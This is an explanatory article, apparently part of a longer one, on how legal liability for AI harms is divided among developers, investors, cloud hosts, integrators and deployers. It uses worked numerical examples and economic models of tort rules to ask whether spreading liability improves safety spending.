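# How Spreading Legal Liability Across AI Developers, Investors and Deployers Affects Safety

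## Who can be sued when an AI system causes harm?

Liability for artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of legal rules that determine who must pay when an AI system injures someone. In the United States, most of these rules come from tort law, the largely judge-made law under which an injured person can demand compensation from whoever is legally responsible for the injury. Tort law already covers AI because it applies to new technologies without new legislation. Liability also affects safety, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend money on preventing them.

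Few AI systems are the work of a single company. One firm trains the model, and others finance it, rent out the computers, build a product on it and offer that product to customers. Lawyers and economists disagree about whether exposing more of these firms to lawsuits would make AI safer.

### One chatbot and the companies behind it

In a statement to the US Senate, Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, described a hypothetical chatbot. A company that provides mental-health services adapts a leading AI laboratory's trained model for people who are struggling, and the chatbot gives advice that makes a user worse. Surman asked whether the laboratory or the company should be liable. Other parties could also be liable, such as a university that buys the chatbot and offers it to its students.

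A *backer* is anyone who finances the laboratory by buying shares, lending money or holding convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). Backers do not write code or read conversations, but they decide whether to provide more money. They could make further funding conditional on an outside safety audit, for example, or ask for a board seat and regular access to test results.

Much of that money pays for computing power, which the laboratory typically rents from a *cloud host*. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a cloud host bills by use, so it already measures how much processing and energy each customer consumes. It can also check who its customers are and cut one off immediately. But its usage data do not show what a chatbot tells a user, and inspecting customers' servers more closely could expose their trade secrets.

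The *developer* is the laboratory, the company that trains the model. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how the developer gathers a vast collection of text, largely from the internet, and trains the model to predict what comes next. Further training adds abilities and curbs dangerous behaviour. Before release, the developer can pay testers to provoke bad answers, a practice known as red-teaming. It also sets the access rules. If it keeps the model on servers it controls, it can turn customers away and watch for misuse, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, it gives up most of that control. Any flaw that remains at release can pass into every product that other companies build on the model.

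The mental-health company is an *integrator*: it builds a product on a model made by another company. It picks the extra training data, the standing instructions, the filters, the age limit, and the point at which the chatbot stops talking and sends the user to a human. The university is a *deployer*, an organisation that puts an AI system to use with customers, staff or the public. It decides which students get access and whether anyone on the staff follows up when a conversation goes wrong. (Terms vary. Curl and Rozenshtein use "deployer" for the company that builds the application, and count an organisation that only uses a finished AI tool as an end user.)

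These parties differ in what they know as well as in what they can do. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers understand their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while the companies further down the chain adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs but are often smaller and less technically capable. In the example, the laboratory may know that its model tends to agree with whatever a user believes, and the university knows that some of its students are in crisis. The danger comes from the combination of these facts, and possibly nobody knows both.

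Real supply chains are also more complicated than the example. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations, connected in a web with loops rather than a line. Many organisations fill several roles at once. Google rents out computing power, trains models and runs its own chatbot; OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT and also offers ChatGPT to the public. An injured person who sues Google as both cloud host and developer gains another legal argument but no new source of money. Public documents also leave out private deals, a gap the paper acknowledges in its own data, so the injured person may not know that some of the companies in the chain exist.

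### What the injured person must prove

A person who sues over harm caused by an AI system needs a legal ground for holding a company liable. The company's role in developing, funding or deploying the system is not enough by itself, and the common grounds require different proof.

Under *negligence*, a party is liable only if it took less care than the law requires. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage, according to *Built to Blame*, an analysis of AI claims by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Courts often treat breaking a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and ignoring industry standards as strong evidence, according to the legal-analysis site Lawfare. So the student's lawyers would look for a test that other laboratories run and this one skipped, and argue that running it would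 have prevented the injury.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. He defends it as the best general basis for AI cases but sees two problems. First, courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely emotional or financial harm only in narrow circumstances, so a student whom a chatbot drives into severe distress, without physical injury, may have no claim against anyone. Second, proof of carelessness is in the company's own files, and obtaining it raises the cost of suing and lowers what a claimant can expect from a settlement. Ramakrishnan would let a case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness when the system clearly malfunctioned, such as when a chatbot urged a child towards suicide.

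Under *strict liability*, a defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that building the most advanced AI also qualifies. A claimant would still have to prove causation and persuade the court that the activity is abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan objects that advanced models produce large benefits for people who never pay the developer, so a developer that must pay for all the harm might withhold abilities that do more good than harm.

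*Product liability* turns on the state of the product. The claimant must generally prove that the defendant sold a product commercially, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) explains. The law recognises three kinds of defect, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, quotes from the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law:

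- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design. The seller is liable even if it took all possible care.
- A design defect exists where a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists where reasonable instructions or warnings would have done the same.

Only the rule on manufacturing defects is fully strict, although people often describe all product liability that way. A design claim depends on what the company should have done instead, much as a negligence claim does. The student might argue that the company should have included an age check or an automatic handover to a crisis line.

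A court can apply product liability to AI only if it accepts that software is a product. American courts long confined the term to tangible things such as cars and drugs. Some have recently extended it to software, including the federal court that let a suit over a teenager's death proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled the matter. The European Union's product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product and extends strict liability along the distribution chain, and member states must write it into national law by December 2026, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). Even where software counts as a product, product liability requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover a model that a developer uses only in-house or one that thieves copy from its servers.

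Abraham and Sharkey conclude in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single rule will fit AI, and that negligence, product liability and strict liability should each govern different uses and harms. In the chatbot case, for example, the student might sue the mental-health company over a defective product and the university for supervising the chatbot carelessly. Adding a defendant therefore often means adding a separate legal test, which the plaintiff may fail to meet.

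### How defendants divide a judgment

Suppose the student wins $10 million, and the court assigns 10% of the fault to the laboratory, 10% to the university and 80% to the mental-health company, which is bankrupt.

Under *joint and several liability*, any liable defendant can be made to pay the whole judgment, so the student may collect all $10 million from the laboratory alone, but cannot recover more than the total harm. *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, by lawyers at Kennedys, explains that defendants often learn of this rule too late because they believe a small share of the fault means a small bill. Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share. The student then gets $1 million from the laboratory and $1 million from the university, and bears the remaining $8 million loss.

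*Contribution* is a defendant's right to recover from the other liable defendants what it paid beyond its share. A laboratory that paid all the damages could seek contribution from the university and the bankrupt company, though it might recover little from the company. Shares do not always depend on fault. Under Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)*, a model statute that many states have adopted at least in part, three jointly liable defendants each have a one-third share.

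*Indemnity* is a contractual promise to cover another party's legal losses. It can shift the entire loss to one party, whereas contribution only evens out what each party pays. *Limited liability* is the rule that shareholders can lose their investment but do not owe the company's debts. An investor who put $50 million into the mental-health company could lose all of it and still owe the student nothing. The rule matters most when a company is *judgment-proof*, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause.

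### Three meanings of spreading liability

People who argue about spreading liability often have different events in mind.

Claimants can name more defendants in a complaint at little cost to themselves. Each added defendant faces legal fees, demands for internal documents and bad publicity, and bears much of that even if it wins. The prospect of being sued might push a company to test more and keep better records, but it might equally lead the company to put less in writing or avoid customers who attract lawsuits. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that suits over health-related AI had not yet produced findings on the merits, so the only spreading visible in the courts in that field was claimants naming more defendants. *AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026) observes that litigation is shifting from developers towards deployers, which is also a change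 in whom claimants sue.

Courts can also find more defendants liable. If a court decides that the mental-health company should have checked users' ages, other integrators learn that their own judges may expect the same precaution. They learn much less from a settlement. Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google have settled several suits over harm to users since January 2026, and no court has had to decide in those cases what either company should have done.

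A company found liable may not be the one that pays in the end. Suppose a court finds both the laboratory and the mental-health company liable, but the mental-health company had agreed to indemnify the laboratory and has insurance that covers the whole judgment. The laboratory then loses little, so it has little financial reason to retrain the model, though the insurer may raise its premiums or require age checks. If the mental-health company is uninsured and fails, its promise is worthless and the laboratory bears the cost. Companies that no claimant sued can also have to pay because of indemnities they signed years before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that these contracts divide losses among the companies, but not between them and the person harmed.

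A rule can therefore spread liability in one of these senses and leave it concentrated in another, so the fact that more parties can be sued is weak evidence about who will spend more on safety.

### The dispute over adding defendants

The case for wider liability comes from the economics of accidents. When several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that spares one of them encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies this reasoning to current law, under which the employee who approves an AI system's last step is exposed to liability but the designer of the faulty component that caused the error is not. If more parties could be held liable, more people would have a reason to look for danger, including investors and cloud hosts, who can refuse money or computing power before a model exists. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest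 that joint and several liability across the whole supply chain may suit output that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children.

Opponents doubt that the risk of being sued makes companies more careful. If five companies each expect to pay a fifth of the bill, each may leave the precautions to the other four. A supplier that cannot judge the risk may leave the market, and the laboratory in the example might refuse all mental-health customers, including careful ones. Dean Ball, a policy writer, warned in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that tort liability could halt the growth and innovation that software has driven for two decades. Ramakrishnan, who favours negligence liability, argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If he is right, it may also discourage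 other companies in the chain from looking for risks.

In a report for Mozilla, the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila proposes an intermediate approach in which companies along the chain share responsibility where a claimant can show fault. Claimants would have easier access to evidence, and stricter rules would apply in some cases. Another intermediate approach is to place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That party can be hard to identify. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that when a chatbot gives false medical information, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company running the application could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it.

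*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) gives courts a fuller list of factors to weigh: each party's expertise, when a safety measure would be most efficient, the context of use, whether a supplier should have foreseen that use, and how involved each party was in the outcome. Both camps could probably accept this list. They disagree about whether a company exposed to liability pays for testing and monitoring, or instead pays for better indemnity clauses and leaves the business.

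## When does it matter for safety which company pays?

Which company the law holds liable can decide whether anyone pays for a safeguard, because in real supply chains some companies cannot pay for the harm, some do not know the risks, and contracts are expensive to write. Without these problems, the companies would take the same precautions whichever of them was liable, and the dispute over adding defendants would be pointless.

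In an invented example, a hospital group (the deployer) uses a developer's model to advise patients about their medicines. A serious failure would hurt many patients at once and cause $100 million of harm. Without precautions, the chance of such a failure this year is 3%. The developer could lower that chance by 1.5 percentage points by retraining the model for $1 million. The hospital group could lower it by 0.75 points by paying pharmacists $0.4 million to review the riskiest answers.

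| Safeguards in place | Chance of failure | Expected harm ($m) | Cost of safeguards ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Pharmacist review only | 2.25% | 2.25 | 0.40 | 2.65 |
| Retraining only | 1.5% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 0.75% | 0.75 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

Expected harm is the chance of a failure multiplied by $100 million. The total is lowest when both companies act, so a liability rule works well here if it gives both a reason to act.

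### When contracts cancel out the legal split

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement whatever the law's starting point. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) uses this idealised result as its benchmark for AI. Under that benchmark, companies that bargain without friction and with full information can allocate a risk well among themselves, and legal intervention would only add costs.

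Suppose the law puts the whole loss on the developer. Retraining saves it $1.5 million in expected damages, so it spends the $1.0 million to retrain the model. Pharmacist review would save it another $0.75 million, but only the hospital group can arrange that. So the developer offers a discount of between $0.4 million and $0.75 million on its licence fee in return for the review, and both companies gain. If the law puts the loss on the hospital group instead, the hospital group hires the pharmacists to reduce its own expected damages and pays the developer an extra $1.0 million to $1.5 million for a retrained model.

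Under an equal split, each company expects to pay $1.5 million in damages if neither acts. If they promise each other to act, the developer's total cost, including the retraining, falls to $1.375 million and the hospital group's to $0.775 million. The law affects which company ends up richer, but they buy both safeguards in all three cases.

Sometimes a developer will invest enough in safety without promising anything about it, because buyers will pay more for a safer product. *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Jacob and Lovat, 2016) models an industrial operator that buys technology from an innovator. Both are strictly liable, and neither can pay for the whole harm alone, although together they can. An innovator with a monopoly can charge the operator the full value of a safer product, so it invests the efficient amount in reliability however the law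 divides the loss. When competition holds the price down, the innovator invests too little. The operator takes too little care in every version of the model, because it never has to pay for the whole harm. The model assumes that the buyer can tell how reliable the technology is, which is optimistic for a hospital group choosing a language model.

All these bargains protect patients only because the law makes the two companies liable for the full $100 million. Without liability, well-informed patients might still push for the safeguards by avoiding the riskier hospitals, but a pedestrian hit by a driver who took the wrong dose has no contract with either company. Li and colleagues cite such outsiders, bargaining costs and unequal information in the supply chain as reasons AI needs liability law. Coase's result therefore supports only the claim that, once companies that can pay are liable for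 the full harm, it does not matter for safety how the law divides that liability among them, provided they can make and enforce the necessary contracts.

### When nobody can check who was careful

Promises between the companies are hard to enforce if the hospital group cannot tell whether the developer retrained the model thoroughly or superficially, and the developer cannot tell whether the pharmacists read the answers or just clicked "approve". Each company then compares the cost of its own safeguard with only what the safeguard would save that company.

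When strict liability is split equally, retraining lowers the developer's expected damages by $0.75 million but costs $1.0 million. Pharmacist review lowers the hospital group's by $0.375 million but costs $0.4 million. Neither company acts, although each safeguard would reduce total expected harm by more than it costs. Economists call this dilution. In general, a company that bears a share *s* of a harm *H* saves money by adding a safeguard only if *s* × Δ*p* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the safeguard's cost and Δ*p* is how much it lowers the chance of harm.

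No split of the loss would lead both companies to act, because the developer acts only if it bears at least 67% and the hospital group only if it bears at least 53%, which adds up to 120%. Under a 70:30 split the developer retrains the model, and under a 40:60 split the hospital group reviews the answers. The legal split matters a great deal here because it determines which safeguard exists. If only one is possible, retraining is the better choice, with a total cost of $2.50 million against $2.65 million for review.

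Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the same problem among people who work together. Everyone can see what the team produced, but nobody can see how hard each member worked, so members are tempted to free-ride. Border (2004), in lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the proof that no rule for dividing exactly what the team produced can lead every member to make the efficient effort. When output falls, nobody knows who slacked, so deterring everyone requires cutting each member's pay by roughly the full loss. In a team of five, those cuts add up to roughly five times the loss, but a rule that only divides the output can take away no more than the loss itself. The same problem applies to damages, because each company would need to face the full $100 million and there is only $100 million to divide.

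The theorem applies to effort that can vary by small degrees. Many safeguards are all-or-nothing, and companies may still adopt cheap ones when liability is split. If retraining cost $0.6 million and the review $0.3 million, each company would act if it bore at least 40% of the loss, so an equal split would lead both to act. With five equal defendants, a company buys a safeguard only if the expected harm it prevents is at least five times its cost. An obvious filter or an age check might pass that test, but a six-month delay to a model's release probably would not. Free-riding among many defendants is therefore mainly a concern for expensive precautions.

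Kornhauser and Revesz (1989) concluded in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* that several sharing rules used by common-law courts are inefficient. Their summary of this work, *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998), describes two firms that dump waste at one landfill, where each extra load does more damage than the last. A firm that dumps more pays a larger share of the clean-up, but the other firm pays part of the added cost, so both dump too much. Under strict liability, this happens whether liability is joint or several, as long as both firms can pay.

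Holmstrom proposes having an outsider run a scheme in which total payments do not have to equal the gain or loss being shared. In accident law, each company might pay the full $100 million, for a total of $200 million. Retraining would then save the developer $1.5 million and the review would save the hospital group $0.75 million, so both would act. The difficulty is deciding what to do with the extra $100 million. Faure (2016), in *Attribution of Liability*, considers letting victims recover in full from every defendant but objects that this could encourage frivolous lawsuits. Paying victims more than once for the same loss also conflicts with the usual cap on what they can recover.

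### Why negligence can lead both companies to act

A negligence rule avoids dilution because a careful company owes nothing. The companies' payments don't have to add up to the harm, because the victims bear the loss if both companies are careful and a failure still happens.

Suppose the courts expect the developer to retrain its model and the hospital group to hire pharmacists for review, and if only one company is careless, it pays for the whole loss. If the hospital group has hired its pharmacists, a developer that doesn't retrain has a 2.25% chance of owing $100 million, an expected cost of $2.25 million. Retraining costs $1.0 million and removes this liability. If the developer has retrained, a hospital group that skips the review has an expected liability of $1.5 million, which it can avoid by spending $0.4 million. Both companies therefore take these precautions, and neither would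 save money by stopping while the other continued.

Both companies might still be careless and share the bill. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, argued that this cannot last under any sharing rule, and Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*, gives a short proof. In the example, the companies would both prefer carelessness only if the developer's share of the $3.0 million bill were less than $1.0 million and the hospital group's were less than $0.4 million. Those shares would total less than $1.4 million, which does not cover the bill. At least one company must therefore prefer to take care, and once it does, the other takes care too because it would otherwise bear the whole loss.

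A company that cares only about its average costs treats a 50% chance of paying all the damages the same as being certain to pay half. Landes and Posner used this reasoning to defend the old rule that a defendant who paid all the damages could recover nothing from the other defendants. In a passage that Golding quotes, they wrote that "a rule of no contribution deters negligence as effectively as one of contribution".

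This result holds only if a company that was the only careless one must pay for all the harm its carelessness caused. In the landfill model, Kornhauser and Revesz find that a negligence rule works under joint and several liability. Under several liability, it can fail if the court assigns part of the damage to the careful firm and the victim cannot collect that part. In the hospital example, suppose a careless developer owes only half of the extra $1.5 million in expected harm because the court assigns the rest to the careful hospital group. The developer then saves only $0.75 million by retraining, so its incentive to retrain is diluted again. A court can avoid this by dividing damages strictly by fault, since a careful company has no fault.

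Negligence also relies on courts to recognise good care. If a court would notice missing retraining only some of the time, the developer would still retrain if the chance of detection was above about 44%, because $1.0 million is 44% of $2.25 million, and would otherwise skip it. Golding found that errors do little to undermine Landes and Posner's result when the companies know no more than the court, because the court can usually adjust its standard to compensate. When the companies know more, the sharing rule starts to matter, and a right of contribution can produce better care than no contribution. This is likely to be the case for AI developers, who know much more about their own tests than a judge does.

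A second weakness is that under negligence, careful companies do not pay for the harm that remains. Suppose the medicine chatbot is worth $1.8 million a year to the two companies, before the cost of safeguards, and nothing to anyone else. With both safeguards, it costs society $2.15 million, so it should not launch. Under negligence, the companies pay only the $1.4 million for safeguards, so they launch it anyway. Under strict liability, they would also pay for the $0.75 million of remaining harm, so they would not launch it. Faure notes that economists generally prefer strict liability for very hazardous activities partly because it affects how much of the activity companies undertake as well as how carefully they do it.

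### When the liable company cannot pay

If the developer is instead solely and strictly liable but has only $30 million of assets, its liability is no longer diluted, but it can lose at most $30 million, even if the judgment is $100 million. Retraining would therefore save it 1.5% of $30 million, or $0.45 million. That is less than the $1.0 million cost, so the developer does not retrain. It would need about $67 million of assets for retraining to pay for itself.

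*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this cap leads a company with few assets to take too little care and to be too willing to start risky activities. The developer expects to lose 3% of $30 million a year, or $0.9 million, so it would launch a product that earned it $1 million a year, even though the product's expected harm was $3 million. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

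A negligence rule reduces the problem, because a developer that takes care avoids liability entirely instead of just making it less likely. If the hospital group does nothing, a careless developer expects to lose 3% of its assets, so it retrains if it has more than about $33 million. A developer with $40 million would retrain under negligence but not under strict liability, and one with $30 million would retrain under neither.

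This ranking depends on the assumption in Shavell's model that taking care requires effort but no money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money. If a company spends money on safety and then goes bankrupt, that money would otherwise have gone to its victims, so the company doesn't bear the full cost of the spending. In the hospital example the effect is tiny, because there is a 1.5% chance that the developer's $1.0 million would otherwise have gone to victims, which lowers the expected cost of the spending by $15,000. The effect would matter more for a company that spent a large part of its assets on safety and had a high chance of failure.

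Better contracts between the developer and the hospital group would not solve this problem. If only the developer is liable, a court can make the two companies pay at most $30 million in total, so retraining saves them only $0.45 million in expected damages, however well they cooperate. The other $70 million of harm falls on people outside the contract. The companies also have a reason to keep liability with the poorer of the two, because moving it to a wealthy hospital group would raise their combined expected bill from $0.9 million to $3.0 million. Cheap contracting helps safety when the companies must pay for all the harm, but otherwise it can help them avoid paying.

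Joint and several liability prevents some of this avoidance. Suppose the hospital group has no money and the developer can pay in full. Under several liability with equal shares, the developer owes at most $50 million and does not retrain. Under joint and several liability, it has to pay the full $100 million because the hospital group cannot contribute, so it retrains.

But joint liability can also remove a developer's reason to make its system safer. In their 1990 work on insolvency, Kornhauser and Revesz found a "domino" effect, in which one firm's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. Suppose retraining in the earlier example makes the failure smaller instead of rarer, reducing the harm from $100 million to $60 million, and the developer has $40 million. Under joint liability with a penniless hospital group, the developer owes $60 million if it retrains and $100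 million if it doesn't. It loses its entire $40 million in both cases, so it has no reason to retrain. Under several liability it owes $30 million or $50 million, so retraining leaves it with $10 million after a failure instead of nothing. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that, under both strict liability and negligence, neither rule is always better when some defendants cannot pay.

Faure is more critical of joint liability in these cases. He argues that making the solvent company pay for harm that others caused may not make it more careful, and may drive it out of useful activities. In the landfill model, the solvent company does become more careful, provided it is rich enough to avoid the domino effect. But Faure's concern about companies leaving is reasonable, because a developer that must pay for the harm caused by every failed deployer may decide not to sell to small deployers.

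### What a liable backer could add

Shavell suggests extending liability to other parties that have assets at stake and can control the injurer's conduct. In the example, the developer still has $30 million, but a backer is now liable for the remaining $70 million. Retraining lowers the backer's expected liability by 1.5% of $70 million, or $1.05 million. This exceeds the $1.0 million cost of retraining, so the backer would pay for it even if the developer contributed nothing.

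However, the backer gains only $50,000 and has to make sure that the retraining happens, so an audit that cost more than that would wipe out its gain. If the backer makes the developer contribute the $0.45 million that retraining is worth to the developer, the two companies can together spend up to $0.5 million on checking and negotiating before the safeguard stops being worthwhile to them.

If the backer cannot observe the retraining, giving the developer $1.0 million for safety does not help much. The developer gains only $0.45 million by spending the money on retraining, so it would rather spend it on something more profitable. A backer that expects this will assume a 3% chance of failure and an expected bill of $2.1 million. It will then charge that much more for its money, or refuse to invest. (How the higher charge affects the borrower's own care is a central question in the theory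 of lender liability.)

If the developer can afford the higher charge, it launches the product without the safeguard. Victims of a failure would then receive full compensation, but a failure would be as likely as before. If the developer cannot afford the charge, it does not launch the product, and patients avoid the risk but lose any benefit from the advice. Careful developers could suffer too. If half of the developers seeking money had retrained their models and the backer could not tell which, it would charge each developer about $1.6 million for the average risk, with no discount for those that had retrained.

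Seeing a risk is not enough either if whoever pays can't act on it. A small shareholder might read a worrying test report and be unable to do anything except decline to invest again. Making that shareholder liable might affect the next funding round, but it would do little to improve the safety of a model the company has already released.

Other proposals for closing the gap face the same difficulty. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken it when they cannot. Joint liability gives companies a reason to monitor one another, but Faure points out that this may be possible for a few firms sharing a landfill and too expensive when there are many. A developer with three large customers could inspect how each of them uses its model, but a developer with a hundred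 thousand could do so only through automated checks on its own servers.

### When suing costs too much

Liability that victims do not enforce has much the same effect as liability that a company cannot pay. For example, if a developer with ample assets is strictly liable for the whole $100 million, retraining saves it $1.5 million in expected liability when victims always sue and win. If they sue and win less than two-thirds of the time, the saving falls below the $1.0 million cost of retraining, and the developer stops retraining.

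How the law spreads liability affects how often victims sue. Faure argues that the cost of pursuing each company separately, as several liability requires, may deter victims from suing. Under joint liability one lawsuit is enough, and the company that pays may be able to settle with the others for less than a trial would cost. Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, adds that joint liability generally makes the claim worth more. In an example by Kornhauser and Revesz, a victim with a $100 claim has an independent 50% chance of winning against each of two equally responsible defendants. The claim is worth $50 on average under several liability and $75 under joint liability, because the victim can collect the full $100 by beating either defendant. More valuable claims lead to more lawsuits and give companies more reason to take precautions.

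But lawsuits also cost money. In the hospital example, a liability rule can reduce the total cost from $3.0 million to $2.15 million a year at most. If adding defendants added more than $0.85 million a year in legal costs, society would be worse off even if both companies became perfectly careful. Large harms can justify a lot of litigation, but a rule that brings five companies into every small dispute may not be worth its cost.

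### When the harm exceeds everyone's assets

Some of the harms people fear from AI are larger than the combined wealth of every company involved. If the example were 100 times larger, a failure would do $10 billion of harm, retraining would cost $100 million and pharmacist review would cost $40 million. Both safeguards would be as worthwhile as before. In this larger example, assume that the developer, the hospital group and the backer have only $1 billion between them.

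Perfect contracts no longer help, because retraining saves the three companies at most 1.5% of the $1 billion they can pay between them, or $15 million. Sharing the loss differently does not help either, because it does not change that total. Joint and several liability fails because no solvent company is left to cover what the others cannot pay. Holmstrom's solution requires each company to pay more than its share, and the companies do not have the money.

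Even a negligence rule now fails to make the companies take care. Landes and Posner's argument worked because two careless companies could not split a $3.0 million bill into shares that were both smaller than the $1.4 million cost of care. Here the companies' expected bill for being careless is 3% of $1 billion, or $30 million, while the safeguards cost $140 million, so they can all remain careless and spend less. The developer would need about $3.3 billion at stake under negligence, or $6.7 billion under strict liability, to retrain when nobody else acts.

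Adding defendants still helps to some extent. A cloud host with $9 billion would close the gap in this example, if it could observe and control the developer's precautions. Companies would also still have a financial reason to take precautions that are cheap compared with their assets. Retraining that cost $10 million, for example, would pay for itself even with only $1 billion at stake. But liability gives companies no financial reason to adopt safeguards that cost more than the companies could save, even when those safeguards cost less than the harm they would prevent. The range of such safeguards widens as the potential harm grows. If a catastrophe would leave no working courts, no company would expect to pay anything, so adding defendants would make no difference.

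Shavell discusses several remedies that do not depend on collecting damages after the accident. A minimum-asset requirement would keep out companies that could not pay damages, but it would also exclude some that were able and willing to cover the expected harm of their activity. Criminal penalties can deter managers who have little money to lose, but they are costly to impose. Direct safety regulation can require a precaution before a company begins a risky activity, whatever the company's assets, but it works only if the regulator knows which precautions to require. Companies that comply can also ignore the harm that remains, so they may still launch products that do more harm than good.

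## What do economic models of the AI supply chain predict?

In an AI supply chain, one company's safety work changes how much the next company has to do. Three recent papers model this, and their results differ on whether it matters which company is responsible. None of them uses data from real companies.

The economic models also cover different policies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari study regulation that sets a minimum safety level a company must meet before it sells anything. De Chiara, Manna and Singh study liability for harm. Tsoy mainly studies what companies do without new rules, but extends the analysis to both regulation and liability.

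### One developer and many customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over an access fee, decides how much safety training to add using its own data, and finally decides how much to sell. If a chatbot misbehaves, for example by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or faces penalties, while the developer in the basic version of the model does not.

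The developer still does some safety training, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. Extra training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The developer's general data is less useful to an agency than the agency's own, so *n* examples from the developer do the work of only n^ρ of the agency's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The number of examples that each agency adds is

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

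Here k_m is the total number of examples at which one more would cost the agency as much as it saves by reducing accidents. This number rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the cost of data.

Suppose k_m is 120 and ρ is 0.5, so the developer's examples count as the square root of their number. If the developer collects 2,500 examples, they count as 50, and each agency adds 70. If it collects 10,000, they count as 100, and each agency adds 20. The total is 120 in both cases. It rises only if the developer collects more than 14,400 examples, which count as more than 120 alone, and the agencies then add nothing. More work by the developer can therefore replace work by the agencies, but it never lowers the total.

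The developer may still train too little, because it pays for all of the training but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose there are ten agencies, and a training example costs the developer $1 and an agency $20. Going from 2,500 to 10,000 examples would cost the developer $7,500 and save the agencies $10,000 in total. But if the two sides have equal bargaining power and the agencies pay by subscription, the developer receives only half of that saving, $5,000, so it stops at 2,500. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more training, but each one negotiates alone.

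In this example, the developer's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because the agencies make up the difference at a higher cost. Underinvestment would reduce safety only if the best amount of developer training were worth more than 120.

Competition, by contrast, generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take sales from its rivals. But having more competitors also lowers each agency's profit, which reduces the amount it is willing to spend.

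### What happens when the developer becomes liable

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable for accidents too. The result depends on whether the law adds new liability or moves existing liability from the agencies to the developer.

New liability encourages safety training by making each avoidable accident more expensive for the companies. But it also makes the business less profitable, so the companies sell less and gain less from making each sale safer. In the economic model, the incentive to invest in safety training is proportional to the avoidable accident cost multiplied by the profit margin that a perfectly trained AI would leave. If new liability raises the avoidable cost by half and cuts that margin by 10%, the incentive rises by 35% (1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35). If it cuts the margin by 40%, the incentive falls by 10%. The margin shrinks most when the developer has to pay for accidents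 that training can't prevent, so liability for unavoidable accidents can reduce spending on preventing avoidable ones.

If the law only moves liability upstream, safety spending and profits stay the same and the access fee rises. Suppose accidents cost an agency an average of 3 cents per unit of use, and a new law makes the developer pay 1 cent of that. The developer then raises its fee by 1 cent. This result applies to AI the earlier bargaining benchmark, in which the legal split does not affect safety.

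The result depends on strong assumptions. In this version of the model, the developer and each agency bargain over the agency's safety training as well as the fee, because a liable developer wants its customers to do a minimum amount of training. A developer with ten large customers might be able to negotiate this, but one that sells to thousands of customers at a posted price probably could not. The agencies must also have been able to pay damages before the law changed. If they were insolvent, moving liability to a rich developer would in effect create new liability, with both of the effects above.

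### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that requiring more safety from one company can make the final product less safe. Their model has a developer and an integrator, and nobody pays damages. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies agree how to share revenue, then the developer builds a model and sets its initial safety level, which the integrator can raise. Revenue is proportional to the safety of the finished product. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it contributes, so doubling a contribution quadruples its cost. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

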